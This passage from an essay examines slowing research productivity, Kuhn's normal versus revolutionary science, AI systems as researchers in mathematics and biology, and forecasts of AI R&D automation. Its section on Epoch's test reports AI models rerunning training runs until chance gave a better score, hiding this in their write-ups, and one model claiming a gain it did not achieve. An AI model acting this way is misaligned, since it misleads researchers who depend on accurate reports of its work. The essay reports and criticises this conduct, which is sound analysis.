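Growth could weaken for several reasons even when ideas are plentiful. Asterisk emphasises competition, citing research that the average company's productivity has grown as fast as before but less productive companies have gained market share. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Nathan Goldschlag works, adds slower spread of ideas between companies, a slower-growing labour force and regulation. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes the abstract of another study of Census data,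 which covered manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. The study found that the returns to a company's R&D had risen sharply, and concluded that competition must be making the results obsolete faster. Each company would then have to do more research just to keep its place.

Supporters of the original finding can answer that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies keep some inventions secret and what they choose to patent changes with the law and with business strategy. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this and also count citations and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts rose per R&D dollar, but neither result is conclusive. Patents can collect more citations because there are more later patents to cite them. The breakthrough measure subtracts each year's average, so it would miss a general decline in novelty.

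The steady link between patents and growth is stronger evidence that patents have kept their value, but it comes from comparing companies in the same period. A company with new patents may grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds little to the economy as a whole. If ideas became less useful to everyone, the effect would appear in the unexplained part of growth, which is the part that fell. Fort and her co-authors mention weaker benefits from other companies' ideas as one possible cause of the fall.

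Asterisk, discussing an earlier version of the study, reports that investors now value the average patent less than they used to. It takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less, but it could equally mean that the technology is worse.

The two studies also measure productivity differently. Suppose 100 researchers add 50 patents in a year to a stock of 1,000, and later 300 researchers add 225 to a stock of 10,000. Patents per researcher have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. But the stock's annual growth has slowed from 5 per cent to 2.25 per cent, so growth per researcher has fallen by 85 per cent. Both teams would be right. Unlike in this example, Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate of the national patent stock has risen, but it would have had to almost triple to keep up with R&D spending.

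Weak competition also cannot explain the results for chips. Manufacturers put the new ideas to use by selling chips with the extra transistors, but each doubling still took many more researchers. This explanation is more plausible for the crop results, because they use the yields that farmers actually achieved.

### Comparing Nobel prizes

Most of these figures concern technology. In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, John Horgan objects that the big bang theory adds nothing to national income but greatly improves our understanding. He also reports that biologists at a meeting on the slowdown thought discovery was speeding up, citing CRISPR gene editing.

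In 2018 Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might compare the 1927 prize for the Compton effect, in which light loses energy when it scatters off electrons, with the 2007 prize for giant magnetoresistance, which made it possible to read denser hard disks. According to UnHerd, 93 physicists from leading departments took part. Each decade's score is the chance that the judges would rate a random discovery from that decade as more important than one from another decade.

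Physicists rated the 1910s through the 1930s highest and later decades lower. Chemists and life scientists saw a small improvement in the second half of the century. Since far more people were doing research by then, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing much less for the money spent on it.

The physics result fits Kuhn's theory, because the best decades include the founding of quantum mechanics. But physicists had had ninety years to see the importance of a 1920s discovery, and only about thirty for one from the 1980s. They also learn the older work as students, as the basis of everything else. A discovery that opened a field will therefore look more important than one that physicists are still putting to use.

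The scores stop at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize, too few to rate, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen thought the scarcity itself a bad sign. The essay *Science is getting harder* reports a wider shift towards older work. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of prizes went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only about half did.

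A longer wait can also mean that good discoveries outnumber prizes. If a field makes two prize-worthy discoveries a year and the committee honours one a year, oldest first, then after forty years it will be honouring work that is twenty years old. The delay would grow every year even though discovery never slowed. The survey has a similar limit, because with a fixed number of prizes a year it can measure how good the best work is but not how much good work there is.

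### Discoveries, ideas per researcher and growth

"Slowdown" can mean that scientists make fewer important discoveries, that each researcher contributes less, or that the economy grows more slowly. The evidence for fewer important discoveries is weak. Drug approvals show little trend since 1970, the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed roughly steady, and only the physicists in the Nobel survey rated later work as less important.

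The best-supported finding is that ideas per researcher have fallen, if an "idea" means a given percentage improvement. The decline appears in chips, drugs and three of the four crops, and it would remain even if the researcher counts were far off. It does not appear in patents per dollar, so saying that inventors produce fewer inventions would go too far. Exhausted paradigms, the burden of knowledge and rivalry between companies could all be causes.

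Research productivity across the US economy fell 41-fold because research effort grew 23-fold while economic growth slowed by less than a factor of two. Fort and colleagues give good reasons to look outside research for part of the cause of that slowdown.

Falling research productivity could still cause a much larger slowdown if research effort stopped growing. If the number of researchers stayed constant and returns diminished as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, productivity growth would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent a year in about twenty years.

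## AI systems as a test of normal and revolutionary research

Historians and economists have to rely on what past researchers did. AI systems allow a more direct test of Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary research, because experimenters can control what a system learns and then see what it discovers. If the two need different abilities, a system trained on existing science should solve puzzles well but rarely replace the framework that defines them.

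### Learning from what people already record

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), Alvin Djajadikerta argues that current AI systems can find patterns nobody had noticed, but only in terms of the variables in their training data. Developers usually train a system to reduce its prediction errors on a dataset, and people decide beforehand what the dataset records. He warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI keeps improving prediction within current frameworks while the ability to ask new kinds of question weakens.

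His main example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they fell with height above the Thames. Farr believed foul air caused disease and collected in low places. In fact, the low districts were closer to the contaminated river. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have inferred that a waterborne microbe was the cause, because nothing in the records represented one.

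In 1854, after Farr's tables, the London physician John Snow asked which company supplied each house with water. Houses whose water came from the sewage-filled stretch of the Thames had about eight times as many cholera deaths as those supplied from upstream. Snow did this by ordinary counting, before the microbe was identified, and his contribution was to record something new. A program that fits a fixed table can't do that, but a system that can propose measurements and have someone make them might. The cholera example is therefore better evidence against predictors than against AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

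Djajadikerta's other argument does apply to agents. A system that generates its own hypotheses has to judge them, and the available measures, such as simulated peer review and agreement with established results, favour ideas that resemble accepted ones. Fit to the data does not always help to choose between theories either. Hendrik Lorentz's theory kept the ether, the supposed medium for light, and Einstein's discarded it, but at first both explained the known measurements about equally well.

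He considers rewarding simplicity. A program called AI Feynman, which looks for the simplest equation that fits some data, recovered all 100 equations in a test drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. But physicists already knew those equations and had chosen the variables. Simple theories can also be wrong, such as J. J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it.

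### Papers that use AI

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for such a narrowing in 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract, and it identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

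To measure the range of topics, the team used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area different batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

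Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so their result does not show that AI shrank science by about 5 per cent, although people often describe it that way. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so those papers can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Some of the gap may also come from how the team selected papers. They chose papers whose titles and abstracts mention AI methods, and shared phrases such as "neural network" could place two papers closer together even if one is about galaxies and the other about tumours. A comparison with papers that share some other technique, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

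Two further findings bear on Djajadikerta's worry. Scientists used AI mostly where data were plentiful, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work. It could also mean that AI papers supply tools, since two users of a tool have little reason to cite each other. The papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers, which fits the second reading.

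Most of the AI papers date from before large language models, and the most common methods included statistical techniques such as support vector machines and principal component analysis. So the study shows how scientists use AI as a tool, but it can't show what an AI system does when it conducts the research itself.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths before Isaac Newton explained them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that can predict orbits also learns Newton's laws. The researchers used those laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

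The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, and gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its other forces were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Newton's law is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For one sample the software returned *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. For each of four other samples it returned a different formula, equally meaningless. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure gave Newton's law every time.

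The force test was harder than it looks because the network received only positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. Not even Newton could have worked out the full force from an orbit, but he would have known that it falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form.

This is good evidence for Djajadikerta's claim that accurate prediction does not require a general law. It is weaker evidence about what AI can discover, because nobody asked the network for a law, and it could not write an equation or run a simulation to check one. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, after the researchers had built his laws of motion into the network.

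### Rediscovering a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test of whole research projects in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Their results were to be compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people and unknown to both models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

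OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch accounted for the slowdown. The method also seems to have been copied from existing techniques. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups downplayed or omitted this. Two newer models did not fully match SDPO either, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

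SDPO improves on an established way of training models, so it is normal science by Kuhn's definition. Epoch's result shows that two leading models fell well short on one piece of normal science, not that AI is confined to it. Epoch compared them with a method that had worked well enough to publish, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably have fallen short too.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test on two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each paper's central question. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI companies make more favourable claims, but these also stop short of revolutionary research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic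 said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI has done far better in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. A year later, AI systems were settling famous questions.

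| Result in 2026 | What it established | Who had posed the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Points in a plane can form more pairs exactly one unit apart than people had thought possible | Paul Erdős, 1946 |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | A map in three variables can meet the conjecture's condition for having an inverse and still have none | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | The standard equations for flowing fluids can break down | Jean Leray, 1934 |
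| Local smoothing (October) | There is a limit on how sharply waves can focus | Christopher Sogge, 1991 |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | The zeros of a function that governs the prime numbers lie where Riemann expected | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres (December) | Some spaces match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly | Topologists, after John Milnor found such spheres in seven dimensions in 1956 |

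People had posed all of these questions in terms that mathematicians already used, so in that sense all six results are solutions to puzzles. Kuhn did not think puzzles were easy, and a solution can still introduce new concepts, so judging whether the work is normal or revolutionary also requires looking at the methods.

Mathematicians understand one of the big proofs of 2026 fairly well. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The usual estimate of how many primes lie below a number *x* is off by roughly *x*^*c*. The Riemann hypothesis implies that *c* is ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies only that *c* is below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected even the weaker version to need new concepts,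 but that the proof needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Others have seen more originality. When Claude made progress in August on how the primes are distributed, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. The unit-distance result used algebraic number theory to settle a question in plane geometry, and Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar crediting such models with "original ingenious ideas". But using a tool from one branch of mathematics in another is different from creating a branch. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building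 new branches of mathematics".

The Navier–Stokes proof set off an argument over how much of it came from people. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before OpenAI announced it, and the company denied them all. The proofs on local smoothing and the exotic spheres are too new for mathematicians to have said much about where the ideas came from. OpenAI published the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), and GeekRadar described the exotic spheres proof in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

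Nobody can yet say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is normal or revolutionary research. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof may contain a new concept, a great many old ones, or both.

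In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede conclude that such a text is not really a proof, because a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. This seems too strict, since the hypothesis is now known to be true and the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it no longer depend on that assumption. But their complaint matters more for Kuhn's theory than for the truth of the hypothesis, because scientists learn by imitating exemplars and cannot imitate a proof they don't understand.

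According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that people who obtain results by prompting an AI often cannot answer questions about them or give talks, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow and few newcomers enter the field. The paper calls such results "verified yet rootless". This is one mathematician's impression after a few months, and the quasi-Riemann proof shows that experts can unpack an AI proof when they want to. If the impression is right, though, AI can solve a field's hardest puzzle without setting off the burst of follow-up work that new exemplars usually bring.

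Mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI and a poor place to look for revolutions. A checker accepts any valid proof, however strange, so Djajadikerta's worry about judges who prefer familiar ideas applies much less. New mathematics also seldom refutes the old, and the historian Michael Crowe argued in 1975 that revolutions never occur in the subject. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a surprising move by DeepMind's AlphaGo program in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests that the proof was not revolutionary, since AlphaGo found a new way to play without changing the rules of Go.

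### An enzyme system that resembles CRISPR

Biology has no such checker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent worked throughout, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

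CNN reported the dispute over credit in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

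This looks like normal science, whoever deserves the credit. CRISPR was the exemplar, and the agents found something similar in data that biologists had already collected. The finding could still lead to a new concept if the biological system does something unexpected, but someone will have to test that in a laboratory.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can do revolutionary research. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, Free Press Journal, October 2026).

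The 1911 cutoff is a good choice because physicists already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and Einstein's insight that a falling person feels no weight. They also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. But nobody had yet combined these into a theory in which mass curves space and time. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted only half the bending of starlight that his finished theory gives, so a system that reached the right figure would have gone beyond anything in its training data.

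Success would refute the claim that a system trained on existing records can never leave their framework. It would mean less if people had chosen the question. "Find a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity" is already a large part of the discovery, and Einstein had to decide for himself that it was worth years of work. The judges would also know the answer. If the system proposed 1,000 theories and the judges picked the one that matches Einstein's, they would have supplied about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), help that the physicists of 1911 did not have. A fair test would require the system to choose one theory and explain its choice.

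Failure would be even harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. Keeping later knowledge out of that data is also difficult, since old texts reach us through modern editions and catalogues. Epoch's experiment was a small version of Hassabis's test, and within months newer models had probably been trained on the paper they were supposed to reinvent.

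General relativity is also a special case because Einstein reached it mainly by thinking about principles, and existing measurements of Mercury were enough to support it. Nobody could have derived germ theory that way from what doctors knew in 1850, so a system that passed the relativity test might still be unable to do what Pasteur did.

### Whether solving puzzles is enough

One reply to Djajadikerta is that AI may not need to start revolutions. The discovery of DNA's structure transformed biology without a preceding crisis, and systems that solve puzzles of that kind quickly would speed up a great deal of science. Kuhn's account also supports this reply, because it holds that anomalies come from precise normal research, which is how astronomers found that Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions by 43 arcseconds a century. Better puzzle-solving should reveal such discrepancies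 sooner.

AI systems will help only if they report anomalies. The models in Epoch's test reran their experiments until the numbers looked good, and a researcher who does this can miss an anomaly. The unexplained part of the shift in Mercury's orbit was less than 8 per cent of the total, most of which came from the pull of other planets. A system adjusting its analysis to get a good result could easily have removed this discrepancy.

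Puzzle-solvers also need a supply of puzzles. Every question in the table above came from a stock that mathematicians had built up since 1859, and solving them faster will use up the stock sooner unless someone adds new ones. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports Tao's view that mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for. If AI systems cannot learn to do this too, the supply of new questions will depend on how fast people can pose them, which makes a large difference to forecasts of research productivity.

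Djajadikerta suggests studying the problem experimentally with groups of AI agents, since nobody can create two real laboratories that differ in only one respect. Researchers could run many groups under different conditions, such as small isolated teams and large connected ones, and see which reorganise their concepts more. They would first need a way to recognise a better set of concepts without already knowing the answer, which he says nobody has yet.

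## Paradigm shifts in forecasts of research productivity

If AI systems solve puzzles faster than anyone poses new ones, a forecast that extends today's rate of discovery will be too high. Forecasters of AI progress mostly handle this problem through the returns to research, usually called *r*, which is the exponent that links output to cumulative effort. They care about *r* because AI companies now use AI in their own research, so better software adds research effort, which improves the software further. Few of these forecasts discuss paradigms at length, and their assumptions about paradigms are mostly implicit in the value of *r* and the decision to hold it constant.

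### When progress speeds up by itself

Let *S* be the capacity of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a given set of chips, and let *R* be all the effort that has ever gone into improving it. Then *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Each doubling of *S* doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort. It therefore takes

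2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days, roughly the pace the research group Forethought assumed in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table covers three generations. Effort is in worker-days, counting the first generation's workforce as one worker.

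| Generation | AI workforce | Effort needed if *r* = 0.7 | Days | Effort needed if *r* = 1.4 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 81 | 40 | 49 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 217 | 54 | 81 | 20 |

Research gets harder whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.4. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows, but software still improves 32-fold in the first 300 days. Forethought suggested this might be similar to a year's progress in the best AI systems at the time, including gains from better chips and higher spending. With *r* at 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 167 days, so *r* cannot stay above 1 forever.

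AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose that research output depends on AI labour with an exponent *a* and on computing power with an exponent 1 − *a*. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies output by only 2^*a*, and progress speeds up only if *r* × *a* is above 1. If *a* is 0.5, an *r* of 1.4 is no longer enough. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

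Coordination is another limit. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be held back by how well they can divide up their work and recombine the results. He considers this a missing parameter in models of the feedback loop.

### How forecasters estimate *r*

The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. Researchers measure output by how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance, counting each halving as one doubling of software. They measure input by counting researchers or papers. In Forethought's roughest estimate, the typical family of computer algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, so *r* is about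 4.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Forethought |

According to Forethought, Epoch's preliminary figure for language models was at least as high as the one for image recognition. Forethought then raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It later halved that range to between 0.5 and 2 because chips would stay fixed. Each adjustment is a guess, and is about as large as the uncertainty it is meant to correct.

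Small errors in estimating *r* matter because the threshold lies inside the range of estimates. Epoch estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If 8 months corresponds to an *r* of 1.4, then 5 months gives 2.2 and 14 months gives 0.8. Research inputs are also hard to count. A count of papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other areas of AI. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to that growth.

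The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts that AI will automate coding first, after which progress will depend on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It combines estimates of how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical one does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. That would mean an *r* of about 0.8 in the formula above, though the two kinds of doubling are not quite the same. Progress speeds up in 38 per cent of the simulations.

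The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was far more optimistic about the loop, with each doubling taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. This corresponds to an *r* of about 2. The forecasters now say they "crudely estimated" the figure from a guess about how long people would need to do the same research without AI.

They also found a mistake in how the old model treated the years before full automation. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. With diminishing returns, the boost wears off. Suppose total past effort doubles every two years, and AI doubles the yearly effort, which then keeps growing at its old rate. Software at first improves twice as fast as it would have without AI, but only a third faster after two years and a seventh faster after four. Correcting this and lowering the estimates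 of how much early AI systems help delayed the forecast date for fully automated coding by about two years.

The assumed rate of diminishing returns matters just as much in the model from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found that steeper diminishing returns and slower automation delayed the forecast date more than any other change. It also said its estimates of algorithmic progress, on which any figure for *r* depends, were still highly uncertain.

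### One paradigm or several

The efficiency data for image recognition and language models begin in 2012, when a deep neural network won the main image recognition contest, and end about a decade later. If deep learning is one paradigm, the data cover only that paradigm, starting with the years when progress was easiest, but if the transformer of 2017 was a paradigm shift, they average over two paradigms.

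Which of these is true can greatly change a forecast. Suppose that software doubled four times while cumulative effort also doubled four times, so the fitted *r* is 1. If a single new architecture supplied two of the software doublings at once, ordinary improvement supplied only the other two, and its *r* was 0.5. Each further software doubling would then take twice as long as the last until another such architecture arrived. A forecast that uses an *r* of 1 assumes that AI systems will find new architectures as readily as people did, which nobody has yet shown.

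The estimate of *r* can also be too low if it is fitted to the last years of an exhausted paradigm, just before a new one arrives. The relevant figure over many paradigms is the long-run power in the model of stacked paradigms, and one decade is too short to measure it.

### Smooth trends, jumps and ceilings

Forecasters treat paradigms in three main ways. Many expect successive S-curves to add up to a smooth trend, though each curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an influential account of how this might work in AI. He began with scaling laws, by which models improve smoothly as companies spend more on training. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million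 model 60 per cent.

New ideas shift that curve. An idea that makes training twice as effective lets a company reach 40 per cent for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that companies find many ideas that improve training by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2 and now and then one by about 10. He guessed that together they shifted the curve by a factor of about 4 a year. Occasionally what companies scale also changes, which he called shifting the paradigm.

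The best argument for a smooth trend is that many small, independent improvements average out. About eight improvements of 1.2 times make a fourfold gain. If they arrive at random at an average rate of eight a year, most years will bring a gain of between 2.4 and 6.6 times. If the whole gain came from tenfold improvements, one would arrive every 20 months on average, and more than half of all years would have none. So the trend is smooth only to the extent that small ideas produce most of the gain.

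Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that critics have been announcing limits of deep learning for ten years and that researchers have overcome them. His group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

But forecasters can extrapolate more than one smooth curve. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and the AI Futures Project extrapolates that measure. Kokotajlo's preferred version assumes that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last. When he assumed steady doublings instead, the forecast date for fully automated coding became five years later, 2034. When he assumed steady doublings every four months, the faster pace seen since companies began training models to reason, the date was 2030. By August 2026 the project was also using coding speed-ups and revenue, and Lifland,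 Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what task length, if any, would amount to full automation.

A second group of forecasters treats paradigm shifts as rare jumps. Kokotajlo also considered modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. The best argument for this approach comes from the history of algorithms. In the survey behind Forethought's figure of 28 per cent, nearly half the families of algorithms hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. Progress in one family is therefore a poor guide to progress after researchers move to another.

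If paradigm shifts are rare, forecasts of research productivity depend heavily on what causes them. If the chance of a shift is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65 per cent. If that chance depends on research effort and AI multiplies the effort by ten, the chance of a shift in a single year rises to 65 per cent. If it depends on people thinking of new questions, and AI only solves puzzles, the yearly chance stays at 10 per cent. Kokotajlo expects shifts to follow soon after AI speeds up research. He names two abilities that current methods may lack: learning continuously from experience, and learning from little data. I think this expectation is the weakest part of the fast forecasts, because the tests of AI researchers so far are mostly about solving puzzles.

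The third way is to treat the current paradigm as having a ceiling. With a fixed number of chips, software cannot improve forever, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Suppose that *r* starts at 1.4 and falls in a straight line to zero over the remaining doublings of software efficiency. It drops below 1, which ends the acceleration, after 29 per cent of those doublings. This happens when software is about 7 times better if the limit is ten doublings away, or about a thousandfold, and about 380 times better if the limit is thirty doublings away. METR's simpler model projects that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient by 2035, so a thousandfold limit would rule out nearly all of that range.

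Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans are the first species able to do science, but not necessarily the best possible. The first AI systems that can automate AI research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves plenty of room to improve efficiency. This is a good argument about the limit on all possible methods, but it is little evidence about deep learning, which could reach its own limit much sooner. Progress would then stall until a new paradigm arrived, and a forecaster who confused the two limits would think the stall was permanent.

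### Progress since 2024

Reasoning models are a recent case that forecasters can check. Until 2023, companies mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to write out chains of reasoning. Amodei wrote that companies were so early in scaling up this training that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also described it as early on its scaling curve, and called it an additional paradigm that might advance alongside pretraining. This is a mild shift by Kuhn's standards, because the new training starts from a pretrained model and nobody had to give up the old method.

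The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, and its rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024, according to an Epoch finding that matheus popst quoted in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum. The commenter argued that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much, and that it might be temporary, because companies were scaling up costly new methods from a very low base. The AI Futures Project had offered a similar explanation in December 2025. It expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used in training. This amounts to a forecast that a paradigm will be exhausted, and it is unusually easy to test.

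The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, published on 5 November. The scores of the company's models on an internal index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they had risen at about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence.

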